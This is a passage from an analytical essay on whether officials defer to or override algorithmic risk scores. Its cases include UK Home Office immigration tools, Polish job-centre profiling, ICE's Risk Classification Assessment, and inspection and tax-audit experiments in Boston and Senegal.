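In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, Privacy International asks the ICO to make the Home Office stop processing data through IPIC and a second tool, or at least to bring both within the law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims, but quoted no statement from it. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* recorded no outcome, and no decision appears to have followed since. The delay may have little to do with the merits of the complaint. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that in June 2026 critics accused the ICO of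 ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened legal action. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), compiled for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, still lists IPIC among the tools that the immigration system is trying out or using.

### Forms that leave no room for an objection

The second tool in the complaint, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, limited what a caseworker could say. The Home Office used it in quarterly reviews of people who wore GPS ankle tags while on immigration bail and faced deportation because of criminal offences. The tool gave each person a harm score based on the offence, and the score determined the minimum time on each kind of device. Someone with a score of 400 or more, which typically corresponded to a six-year prison sentence, would spend about 12 months on an ankle tag and then 30 on a handheld tracker that checks fingerprints.

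Privacy International explains that the tool could recommend only keeping the ankle tag (red) or moving to the handheld device (green). It could not recommend ending tracking, and the review forms had ready-made wording for keeping or changing a device but none for removing it. The training guides told caseworkers to consider whether tagging was proportionate at all, but a caseworker who concluded that it was not had no form on which to record this.

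Later quality checks also gave caseworkers who wanted to avoid doing the work twice a reason to keep the ankle tag. A checker could send a case back for amendment if the caseworker had moved someone to the handheld device, but only sent a report with feedback if the caseworker had kept the tag.

Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office says it used the tool in every case, staff completed 1,768 quarterly reviews. They kept the ankle tag in 1,542, switched to the handheld device in 210 and ended tracking in 16, or 0.9%. Privacy International cites the 0.9% as evidence that the review was defective, but even careful reviewers might have ended tracking rarely, because the law required the Home Office to track these people unless doing so was impractical or would breach their human rights. The figures also do not show how often staff overrode the tool by keeping a tag after a green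 recommendation or changing the device after a red one. The effect of leaving an option out of a tool is easier to measure where the agency later changed the tool, as happened in US immigration detention.

The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved effort. But in May 2024 it told one man's solicitors in writing that staff had entered his details into a support tool that recommends decisions.

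Sometimes staff do object, but the agency has no means of acting on their objections. In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a border watch-list system unrelated to IPIC. Its *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes how a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time until Helios replaced the old system in October 2024. After that, border staff who found an error had to report it to whoever owned the original data. They had no dedicated way to do this, and the Home Office told them to leave out personal information, which made it almost impossible to identify whose record was wrong.

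In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer make the changes. These staff had noticed errors and tried to get them fixed, so they were not deferring to the computer. The wrong records stayed in use, and officers wrongly held some travellers for extra checks. An inspector who sees that a firm's risk flag rests on an outdated record could have the same difficulty, although a watch-list entry is not a risk score. Rejecting the flag closes one case, but the tool may raise it again next month unless someone corrects the data.

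### Poland's job centres and the fear of blame

Poland offers better evidence that staff can go along with a tool they dislike. From 2014 to 2019, its job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account by Jedrzej Niklas, explains that the system used 24 pieces of data, eight from registration and the rest from an interview at a computer. The first profile held the 2% to 5% who were likely to find work soon. About two-thirds of people went into the second, which received most of the support. Around 30% went into the third, which was for people with problems such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little in practice.

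The clerk could accept or change the result. According to early statistics, clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results. Niklas reports that most lacked time to consider the results in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The labour ministry had presented the algorithm as advice and left the final decision to staff, but it also wanted job centres to decide cases more uniformly.

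Few clerks seem to have accepted the results because they thought well of the system. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Those answers came from offices, not individual clerks, and may not date from the same period as the override statistics. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) link staff opinion to overrides more directly in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*. Using interviews, documents and statistics, they found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it, and they attribute this reluctance partly to policy and to how the job centres were organised.

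Fear of blame can stop a clerk from overriding even a result that they think is probably wrong. Let *q* be the chance, in the clerk's own judgement, that the result is wrong. Let *A* be the blame for accepting a wrong result and *O* the blame for overriding a right one. The expected blame is *qA* for accepting and (1 − *q*)*O* for overriding, so overriding is the safer choice for the clerk only when

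*q* > *O* / (*O* + *A*)

If supervisors blamed a clerk equally for wrongly accepting the algorithm's result and wrongly overriding it, the clerk would override whenever the result was more likely wrong than right. Now suppose that a mistaken override brings ten times as much blame as a mistaken acceptance, perhaps because a clerk who accepted the result can blame the algorithm. The clerk would then override only if the chance that the result was wrong exceeded 10/11, or about 91%. A clerk who is 80% sure that the algorithm has put a client in the wrong group would still accept the result.

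The *r*/*e* bound, which is the override rate divided by the tool's error rate, is the largest share of errors that clerks could have corrected. With an override rate of 1%, they caught at most a fifth of the errors if 5% of the profiles were wrong, and at most a thirtieth if 30% were wrong. If only 1% were wrong, they could have corrected nearly all of them. These error rates are assumptions. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, which suggests that mistakes were not rare, but that conclusion doesn't give a value for *e*.

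Override records also miss some of the disagreement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. For instance, when a client described the main obstacle to finding work, the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options. A clerk who expected a bad result could choose a different option, and the system would then produce a better profile that didn't need overriding. In terms of the bound, a successful workaround lowers *e* and leaves *r* unchanged. It also hides the algorithm's faults from the people who could fix them.

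These clerks were administering benefits, not looking for breaches of the law. Help was already scarce before the algorithm was introduced. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, note that in 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place on an employment programme, and that job centres were short of staff. The law that introduced profiling also gave people no right to challenge the computer's decision, so a clerk who accepted a wrong decision was less likely to be confronted with the mistake later.

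The risk of blame may be different for a tax auditor or safety inspector. A firm that thinks an inspection was unjustified can complain, which makes accepting a bad flag riskier for the official. But if the official rejects a flag and the firm later causes a serious accident, investigators will find the rejection in the file. Where officials fear that outcome most, they could need even stronger grounds to override a flag than job centre staff do. The Polish figures show that staff who can override a tool may hardly ever do so, even when they think poorly of it, but they don't show which pressure would be stronger in a regulatory agency.

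### Reviewing a score without the reasons

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is closer to regulatory enforcement than the Polish case, because the tax authority was looking for fraud and error. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no information about why the authority's model had given an application a high score.

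A reviewer who knows why an application was flagged can start by checking that reason. If the flag is based on the number of childcare hours claimed, the reviewer can compare that number with the provider's invoice. Without a reason, the reviewer has to search the whole application for a problem that may not exist, and cannot easily tell when to stop. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong still cannot be sure the flag was a mistake, because the model may have detected something the reviewer missed.

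Stated reasons would also change the workload. In the invented example, suppose a stated reason cut the time to check a file from 12 minutes to four. The reviewer could then check all 60 files in 240 minutes and still have time to write up 14 rejections. However, a reviewer who checks only the stated reason may overlook errors elsewhere in the file.

Missing reasons explain only part of the scandal. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry in 2020 also criticised the harsh application of the law, under which parents could have to repay a full year's allowance over a small paperwork mistake. A reviewer who understood every score would still have been working under that rule, so even a correct flag on a minor error could have ruined a family.

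## What happens when an agency changes the recommendation

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has several times changed what its software can recommend about detaining immigrants, and its records show what officers did before and after each change. Detention is not regulatory enforcement, and it is far more serious than inspecting a firm. But ICE officers, like inspectors and unlike judges, work for the agency that sets the tool's rules and answer to supervisors there.

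### The Risk Classification Assessment

Since January 2013, ICE has used the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide to help decide whether to detain someone during their deportation case. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes how it works, based on more than 1,700 pages that the Department of Homeland Security released after a lawsuit. An officer first records any special vulnerability, such as serious illness or pregnancy. The software then checks whether the law requires detention, as it does after certain convictions. Next it adds up points for danger to the public, mainly from criminal records, and for flight risk, mainly from an interview about matters such as family and housing. It rates each total as low, medium or high.

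The two ratings together determine the recommendation. The tool originally had four: release, detain with the option of release on bond (money the person loses if they fail to appear), detain without bond, or refer the decision to a supervisor. The officer must say whether they agree and explain any disagreement. A supervisor then reads the recommendation and the officer's comments and makes the final decision. When the tool refers a case to the supervisor, it recommends neither release nor detention, so there is no override to justify.

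ICE told supervisors from the start that the tool did not replace local policy. Some offices detained everyone with a drink-driving arrest, while others set a standard bond of $25,000, so supervisors often had to override the tool to follow their own office's rules. In February 2013 they overrode 25% of its recommendations. At that time the tool recommended release for 0.8% of people, but ICE released 10%. So in most releases, the tool had recommended something else or left the choice to a supervisor.

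Evans and Koulish also asked for the evidence behind the choice and weighting of the risk factors but received none. Without a record of how often the scores were wrong, nobody can calculate the *r*/*e* bound for this tool.

### The change of June 2017

On 5 June 2017, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release for anyone and cut the number of cases the tool left to supervisors by two-thirds. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) treats the change as a natural experiment and finds that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

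The main reason to think that the tool caused the fall in the release rate is that the fall was sudden. Early in 2017, President Trump had signed an order that, as the ABA Journal recounts, called for an end to "catch and release", and ICE was arresting more low-risk people that year. But changes like these would have lowered the release rate gradually, over weeks or months. ICE had much the same officers, detention centres and kinds of cases just before and just after 5 June, so the new software probably caused the sharp drop, unless ICE also sent officers a memo that week telling them to take a harder line.

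Before the change, officers virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain. Hausman finds that they did so only slightly more often afterward, although the tool was recommending detention for many more people. After the change, at least 90% of recommendations were for detention, and about 5% of all decisions were releases. Even if every release went against a detention recommendation, ICE followed at least roughly 94% of those recommendations.

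After June 2017, supervisors reinforced the effect by becoming more likely to overrule officers who chose release against the tool's recommendation. This counteracted the officers' slightly greater willingness to disagree with the tool.

Because ICE made both changes on the same day, the estimate measures their combined effect. Sending fewer cases to supervisors may have mattered as much as removing the release option, since many releases had not started with a recommendation to release. Hausman also could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores.

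### Low-risk people in New York

Records from ICE's New York office show in more detail what officials did with low-risk cases. *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), written for people suing ICE, analyses 20,433 decisions from January 2013 to September 2019. The table covers people whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk. In each case, the tool recommended release, recommended detention or left the decision to a supervisor.

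| Year | People rated low risk | Tool recommended release | Tool left it to a supervisor | ICE detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 1 | 116 (35%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 1 | 94 (76%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 0 | 66 (58%) |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 72 | 208 (85%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 144 | 158 (97%) |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 62 | 67 (96%) |

In 2018 and 2019, the tool recommended detention for only 27 of these 233 people and left the other 206 to a supervisor, with no recommendation. ICE detained 225 of the 233 without bond. Even if those 225 included all 27, they also included at least 198 of the 206 (96%). In those cases the supervisors had no recommendation to defer to, and the tool's ratings pointed towards release.

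New York officials were also rejecting release recommendations before ICE removed them. In 2016, ICE detained at least 35 of the 82 low-risk people the tool recommended releasing (43%). Between January and 5 June 2017, it detained at least 112 of 148 (76%).

Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found a similar shift in a larger set of New York records. Among people rated a low danger to the public, the override rate rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. The rate dropped quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. The new software therefore partly matched what New York officials were already doing. Hausman's national estimate can still be right, because it measures only the sudden drop in releases on 5 June, not the whole decline.

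The tool had lost another option, recommending bond, two years earlier. It recommended bond in 21% of New York cases until 13 February 2015 and in none after that. Officials offered bond to 559 of 3,920 people in 2014 and to just one of 1,524 in 2016, although they still had the legal power to offer it. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than Hausman's, because ICE also changed its enforcement priorities and the mix of people it arrested during those two years.

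### How officers changed the tool

Officers also influenced the software. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. They measured how often officers recorded a disagreement with the tool and called these disagreements dissent.

| Version of the algorithm | Dissent when the tool rated danger low | Dissent when the tool rated danger high |
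|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (in use after the 2012 election) | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3 (in use before the 2016 election) | 20.3% | 1.7% |

Officers disagreed with low ratings much more often than with high ones, and by 2016 they hardly ever disagreed with a high one. Koulish and Calvo interpret the gap as evidence of a punitive bias. Some of the gap may come from the law, because a person with a serious conviction is likely to get a high rating, and ICE may also have to detain them. The records also do not show whether the officers were wrong to disagree.

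The timing of the dissent is harder to explain with the facts of the cases. As the 2016 election approached, officers' overall rate of dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14%, although the algorithm stayed the same. On 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Officers dissented from 26% of low ratings on average over the 44 days around the endorsement, but from 43.5% one day after it and 53.1% two days after. The jump was brief, and the daily figures are noisy because the tool gave only about 115 low ratings a day, but the endorsement could not have made the tool less accurate.

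ICE responded to the disagreement by changing the tool's scoring. In January 2014, its headquarters told field offices that it was bringing the tool closer to the decisions staff were making and expected supervisors to override it less often. It raised drug possession from low to medium severity and lowered the number of points needed for a medium rating. A single possession charge in the past five years now ruled out a release recommendation. ICE also lowered the severity of a few offences, such as petty theft. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based these changes on supervisors' decisions to detain people with criminal records, rather than on evidence that people with low ratings had committed new crimes after release.

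In February 2015, ICE rewrote the flight-risk score to match the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities. Anyone who had entered the country after 1 January 2014 could no longer get a low flight-risk rating. Koulish and Calvo see this as a further concession to officers, but the evidence is weaker than for the 2014 changes, because the new scoring followed a change in national policy and also stopped counting minor traffic offences towards danger.

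These changes make the tool's override rate hard to interpret. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE judged the tool's performance by how often officers overrode it. An agency that does this can lower the override rate *r* by adjusting the tool to agree with its staff, even if the staff become no more deferential and the tool becomes no more accurate. If the staff were wrong, the adjustment builds their mistakes into the recommendations, so the error rate *e* rises while *r* falls.

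### Obeying a policy or trusting a prediction

Officers may have released fewer people because they trusted the software's risk assessment, which would be automation bias. But they may instead have treated the recommendation as an order from management, whatever they thought of its accuracy, or they may have wanted to detain most people anyway.

Trust in the tool's predictions is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. Hausman reports that before June 2017, officers overrode release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode detention recommendations. Officers who trusted the tool would have followed both kinds of recommendation. The New York supervisors also detained nearly every low-risk person whose case the tool left for them to decide.

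A preference for detention explains why officers followed one recommendation and rejected the other, which is a form of selective adherence. Officers are unlikely to have changed their minds in the week of the sudden drop in June 2017, so their preference does not explain it. They also did not always favor detention. In New York in 2013, the tool recommended detention for 95 low-risk people, and ICE released or offered bond to at least 29 of them.

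Obedience to policy explains both the sudden drop and why supervisors began to overrule more releases. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may have followed detention recommendations so closely because they lack independence. In one study of criminal bail that Hausman cites, judges, who are independent, overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain.

Obedience alone does not easily explain what officers did in the earlier years. The tool was based on management's policy then too, and the Obama administration had meant it to steer officers away from detention, yet officers often overrode it. They may have been following their own office's rules, which ICE had told them they could do.

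Convenience may have been one reason. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, points out that after June 2017 an officer who wanted to release someone had to override the tool. But convenience cannot explain the New York cases that the tool left to supervisors, who could choose either outcome without an override.

The best explanation is probably that many officers already leaned towards detention and that, from 2017, their managers wanted more of it. The software change removed a recommendation that officers often rejected anyway. An agency might find it much harder to use software to make inspectors do something they oppose, such as leaving alone a type of firm they distrust.

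The government denied having a no-release policy. In 2020 a federal judge in Manhattan nevertheless relied on the government's own data to issue a preliminary injunction that applied to New York, according to The Daily Beast's *Is ICE's 'Risk Tool' Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?* The injunction was provisional, so it did not settle what ICE had told its officers.

To tell whether officers were obeying instructions or trusting the software, researchers would need to know what instructions officers received and when. If some offices got the new software a week before any memo, a drop in releases during that week would be the effect of the software alone. An experiment could test this more directly. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which a judge received risk scores and a recommendation for a randomly chosen set of criminal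 cases.

A similar trial with ICE officers could use invented files and vary the risk rating and the recommendation separately. Officers who trusted the prediction would respond to the rating, while officers who were obeying policy would follow the recommendation even when the rating contradicted it. Telling some officers that the recommendation came from headquarters and others that it came from a statistical model would also help distinguish trust from obedience, because only officers who were obeying policy would have a reason to favor a recommendation from headquarters.

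A regulatory agency could change its policy through software in the same way. If a tax authority's tool could recommend an audit, a manager's review or no action, removing "no action" might increase audits without any change to the written rules. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other policy change.

### The tool in 2025 and 2026

ICE appears to have kept the tool. In a December letter, Rep. Grijalva's office (2024) described it as in use. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings From an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*, which examined the AI inventory of DHS, ICE's parent department, found that DHS had shut down several AI programs by the end of 2024 but kept this one. DHS also kept the Hurricane Score, a newer model that predicts which people on electronic monitoring will abscond.

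The tool may now have little effect on detention decisions. In July 2025, DHS told ICE staff that people who had entered the country without being admitted must stay in detention throughout their deportation proceedings unless the department granted them parole, a permission to leave custody. A low risk score cannot lead to release under that rule, except perhaps by supporting a parole request. An officer who accepts a detention recommendation in such a case may have no power to do anything else, so a high rate of agreement with the tool would not show whether officers trust it.

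The rule may not last. Villagran (2026) reported in September, in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, that hundreds of federal judges had ruled against it and that the Supreme Court might soon make the final decision. ICE was holding 66,978 people on 9 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Non-Detained Docket (NDD)*. ICE does not seem to have published how often its officers overrode the tool in 2025 or 2026.

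## When inspectors and auditors set the score aside

Restaurant inspectors in Boston and tax inspectors in Senegal have worked through programmes that mixed cases chosen by an algorithm with cases they chose themselves. Both groups left many of the algorithm's cases undone. Because these inspectors enforce hygiene and tax law, the results are more directly relevant to regulatory enforcement than those from job centres and immigration detention. They also count against the idea that officials generally defer to scores. Setting the score aside was probably a mistake in Boston but may have been sensible in Senegal.

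### Boston's restaurant inspectors

Boston's 20 to 30 health inspectors cannot visit every restaurant as often as the city would like. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways of deciding which restaurants to inspect first.

The trial ran for four periods of about two weeks in February and March 2016. At the start of each period, the head inspector asked the inspectors to rank the restaurants in their area. A simple algorithm also ranked the restaurants by their average number of violations in past inspections. A machine-learning model produced a third ranking from the same inspection records and from data on the review site Yelp, such as customers' ratings, price range and noise level. The city took the top 15 restaurants from each ranking, shuffled them and gave each inspector one combined list.

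The researchers measured each visit by the violations the inspector found, weighted by severity. A minor fault such as standing water counted for one point, a critical one such as fruit flies for two, and a direct risk of food poisoning, such as poor refrigeration, for five. Restaurants from the inspectors' own rankings averaged 8.19 points. Those from the simple algorithm averaged 4.02 points more and those from the machine-learning model 4.51 more, an increase of about 50% in both cases. The difference between the two algorithms was too small to distinguish from chance.

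Yet inspectors visited only 31% of the restaurants in the machine-learning model's top 20 and 32% of those in the simple algorithm's, compared with 61% of those in their own top 20.

Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues analyse the trial again in a later paper, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, which does not name the city. They separate restaurants in the top 20 of only one ranking from those in the top 20 of several. The figures change a little, but the pattern is the same.

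| Ranking that placed the restaurant in its top 20 | Restaurants | Visited | Average points when visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 171 (58%) | 6.8 |
| Machine-learning model only | 108 | 29 (27%) | 11.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 28 (29%) | 11.7 |
| Two or three rankings | 176 | 52 (30%) | 14.5 |

Visit rates were low partly because inspectors were short of time. They visited only 280 of these 674 restaurants (42%), so with no preference between the rankings they would have visited about 42% of each group. Instead, they clearly favoured their own picks. They also visited only 30% of the restaurants that two or more rankings placed near the top, even though these turned out to be the dirtiest.

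Inspectors found an average of 9.2 points per visit in the 280 visits. If they had made the same number of visits to restaurants that at least one algorithm ranked highly, we estimate that they would have found about 13 points per visit, or 40% more, assuming that the restaurants they skipped were like the ones they visited.

That assumption could be wrong, because nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were. An inspector might skip a restaurant with a terrible record because they know it has a new owner. The machine-learning model's picks would have been no better than the inspectors' own if the 79 restaurants that inspectors skipped averaged about 5 points, against 11.8 for the 29 they visited. That would require inspectors to be very good at telling the dirty restaurants on the model's list from the clean ones, which seems unlikely given that their own top picks averaged only 6.8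 points. Some of the algorithms' advantage may still come from inspectors choosing well among the suggestions.

### Why they kept to their own picks

When city staff asked afterwards, inspectors most often said the recommendations ignored distance. Glaeser and colleagues checked this against the routes and found that inspectors often had an algorithm-ranked restaurant closer to them than the one they drove to next. Inspectors also did not do clearly better at reaching restaurants with overdue inspections, more serious violations or more customers.

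A more likely reason is that the lists conflicted with the inspectors' own ideas about which restaurants are dirty. People involved in the trial recalled that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood, cheaper restaurants and older businesses. The restaurants that only inspectors ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 for the machine-learning model's picks and 3.2 for the simple algorithm's. The differences on the other attributes were small, and Glaeser and colleagues do not claim to have settled the cause.

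The algorithms also had faults. Glaeser and colleagues found that both gave higher priority than inspectors did to restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. Some inspection departments are wary of such targeting because they also want to be fair. Both algorithms also relied on past violations, which depend partly on how strict the previous inspector was.

Dislike of algorithms probably played little part. The city called the mixed list a "new way of doing inspections" and said its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, without mentioning an algorithm. Inspectors discounted somebody else's suggestions in favour of their own. This counts as algorithm aversion if the data team's suggestions were better, but inspectors might have treated a colleague's list the same way.

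The head inspector had also asked inspectors to rank restaurants in the order they planned to visit them, so some may have visited their own picks because they had already planned to, without judging the other entries. Glaeser and colleagues think this unlikely, since inspectors normally decided during the day where to go and knew the city would add to their lists.

The city kept experimenting with targeting for a few years, then returned to a system based on required inspections and complaints. To see whether other places had similar trouble, Glaeser and colleagues contacted inspection departments in the 100 largest US cities and interviewed 29 of them, covering 37 cities. Seven used a data-driven algorithm. All 29 left the final choice to inspectors, and the departments that had tried sophisticated models had abandoned them for simpler ones.

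Managers defended this discretion by saying that software might miss things. One said that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more inspections as the season approaches, because busy kitchens fall behind on hygiene. But inspectors who have the final say may not look at the software. In one department that offered recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used them, and only four used them every week.

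Few of those inspectors seem to have thought badly of the tool. In their department's survey, 6% called it not useful, 47% called it useful or extremely useful, and most of the rest were neutral. Polish job centre clerks, by contrast, were critical of their tool but rarely overrode it, so staff opinions of a tool are evidently a poor guide to whether they will follow it.

### Senegal's tax inspectors

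Until 2017, tax inspectors in Senegal chose every firm they audited. From 2018, researchers worked with the tax administration to select some audits by risk score (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022, *How to target enforcement at scale?*). In a full audit, a team visits the firm and can request information for up to 12 months. Each tax office chose half of its full audits, and the other half were selected by risk score. In a desk audit, one inspector checks a firm's returns from the office. Inspectors chose 45% of the desk audits, 45% were selected by risk score and 10% were drawn at random.

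The researchers calculated the score by comparing a firm's tax returns with outside records, including customs data and government payments, and by checking for figures that were out of line with those of similar firms. They used an open formula that inspectors could easily understand. They had too few past audit results to make much use of machine learning. Senior officials pressed inspectors to put equal effort into both halves of the programme, but nobody's pay or career prospects depended on doing so.

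*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits chosen by the score than audits chosen by inspectors. The score's audits also detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. The score did not reduce corruption, although one argument for taking the choice away from inspectors is that they might spare firms that pay bribes.

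These are the latest figures, and they have changed a good deal between versions. In 2022, Bachas and colleagues found that inspectors were only four points less likely to start the score's audits, and that the payments demanded were statistically equivalent. Another 2025 version reported gaps of 18 points and 89%. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 17 points and 47%. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in a World Bank review also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reran the code and reproduced every table and chart in the main part of the paper. This confirms that the data and code produce the published results, but the choice of method could still affect them. Every version finds that inspectors neglected the score's cases, but the size of the gap in detected evasion is much less certain.

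Some of that gap may come from audits that never took place, but the score also seems to have selected worse cases. In the 2022 analysis, among audits that inspectors started, those selected by the score were five percentage points less likely to uncover evasion. The firms that inspectors chose themselves also reported revenues 50% to 80% larger on average, so the same rate of evasion would have brought in more money.

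The score was more likely than inspectors to pick a firm that was evading tax when outside records existed for that firm, but less likely when they didn't. Bachas and colleagues could match such records to only about 28% of taxpayers, so for most firms the score was based on little besides the firm's own declarations. An ideal reviewer would have followed the score for firms with outside records and relied more on experience for the rest. Inspectors who neglected the score's cases without making this distinction would have missed some good ones.

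The IGC, an economic research centre, treats Senegal as a case where implementation was the main bottleneck, because officials did not carry out the audits that the algorithm selected. That explanation fits Boston better than Senegal. If the audits selected by the score detect less evasion even when inspectors carry them out, making inspectors complete the whole list would increase the number of audits but not the average evasion detected per audit. Bachas and colleagues attribute their results to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data, and estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. On that account, the inspectors' reluctance was not algorithm aversion, since the algorithm did not outperform them.

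### Where officials had less to contribute

A second experiment with Senegal's tax administration had the opposite result. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) describes a property tax census in Dakar, the capital. The tax administration had to estimate the market rent of more than 41,600 properties with almost no reliable records of rents or sales. In 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, officials relied on their own judgement. In 47 others, an algorithm calculated the value from satellite images and from features that officials recorded on site. The researchers also tested a version of the algorithm that used no information from officials.

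Certified assessors valued 2,289 of the properties to provide a benchmark. Compared with the officials' judgement, the first algorithm cut the average error by 45%, and the version without officials' information cut it by 56%. That version did better because officials had entered some property features incorrectly.

The algorithms also made the tax fairer. Officials undervalued most properties, especially expensive ones, so owners in the top fifth faced an effective tax rate of 1.7% instead of the 8.6% the law implied. The two algorithms raised that rate to 5.2% and 6.6%. Officials did better only on the cheapest fifth of properties, which they were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue.

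Officials undervalued expensive homes, more likely because they did not know what such homes were worth than in return for favours. They made the same mistake when the researchers showed them photographs and they had nothing to gain. In a survey, they said they supported using an algorithm for the task.

Knebelmann and colleagues say the two Senegalese studies differ because they could calibrate their algorithm on 4,916 professional valuations, whereas nobody had a comparable record of how much tax each firm had evaded. They also note that the audit score was compared with the judgment of highly skilled tax officials. The property study helps show when an algorithm is likely to do better than officials, but it offers little evidence on whether officials would follow one, because they did not set the values in the neighbourhoods where the algorithm was used. The task was also to value buildings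 for tax rather than to look for breaches.

In Peru, the environmental enforcement agency OEFA tested an algorithm for assigning cases against firms to legal analysts, a decision its managers usually make. The agency must drop any case that runs past its legal deadline. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts, some of whom received their cases from the algorithm instead of a manager. Analysts completed 40.4% of manager-assigned cases on time. Automated assignment lowered that rate by about five percentage points, though the evidence for the drop is fairly weak (p = 0.07). The researchers attribute it to managers' knowledge of their staff, which let them give complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm did not score firms for risk and analysts did not review its choices, so the trial shows only that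 automating a decision can lose useful knowledge held by the people who usually make it.

### Scores that add work and scores that save it

Officials in Boston and Senegal ignored algorithms, while Polish clerks and perhaps some Home Office caseworkers routinely approved recommendations. This may be because following the score affected their workloads differently. A clerk who accepts a profile has finished with the file, but a tax inspector who accepts a flag then has to do an audit, perhaps of a firm they know nothing about.

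A simple model shows how this could work. Let *s* be the chance, in the official's own opinion, that following the score will lead to a good result, and *j* the chance that their own judgement will. Let *d* be the extra time that following the score takes, which is negative if it saves time. Finally, let *v* be the amount of work that the official thinks a good result is worth. The official follows the score when

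*s* − *j* > *d*/*v*

Suppose a tax inspector thinks finding a serious case of evasion is worth 100 hours of work, and that auditing the firm flagged by the score would take 20 hours longer than auditing the familiar firm they would otherwise choose. Then *d*/*v* is 0.2, and the inspector will follow the score only if they believe auditing the flagged firm is at least 20 percentage points more likely to uncover serious evasion.

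Now suppose a reviewer can accept a flag in one minute or read the file in 12, and thinks a correct decision is worth 40 minutes of work. Then *d* is −11 minutes and *d*/*v* is about −0.28. The reviewer will accept the flag even if they think reading the file would make them right 27 percentage points more often. Two officials with the same low opinion of a score and the same trust in machines could therefore behave in opposite ways.

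The model also distinguishes between officials ignoring a score to avoid extra work (a high *d*) and ignoring it because they think they know better (a high *j*). The field studies offer some evidence on each.

Two findings from Senegal support the workload explanation. In the 2022 analysis, inspectors were more reluctant to start cases selected by the score when they were full audits, which take far more effort than desk audits. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly chose some of the desk audits and gave inspectors a summary of the main risks the score had detected, along with detailed outside data on the firm. Inspectors were more likely to start these audits but did not recover significantly more tax from them.

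This is the closest any of the studies comes to a test, because the summary was meant to make the inspector's work easier. But it may also have persuaded inspectors that the firm was worth auditing, which would raise *s* as well as lower *d*. The researchers also provided summaries for cases that inspectors had chosen themselves or that were drawn at random, so a general increase in audits does not show that inspectors had avoided the cases selected by score because of the extra work.

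In an earlier summary of the Senegal study, Brockmeyer reported that audits selected by the score were faster and needed fewer staff than those inspectors chose themselves, yet inspectors were still less likely to carry them out. This is evidence against the workload explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the comparison covers only audits that took place. Inspectors may have picked the easy audits from the score's list and left the hard ones.

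In Boston, inspectors who followed the algorithm visited its picks instead of their own, and its picks were often closer. Dirtier restaurants create more work later, because the city has to reinspect within 30 days of finding critical violations. But a dirty restaurant that inspectors leave alone may prompt a complaint, which also requires a visit. Since following the algorithm made no clear difference to workload, the Boston results are better explained by the inspectors' confidence in their own judgement.

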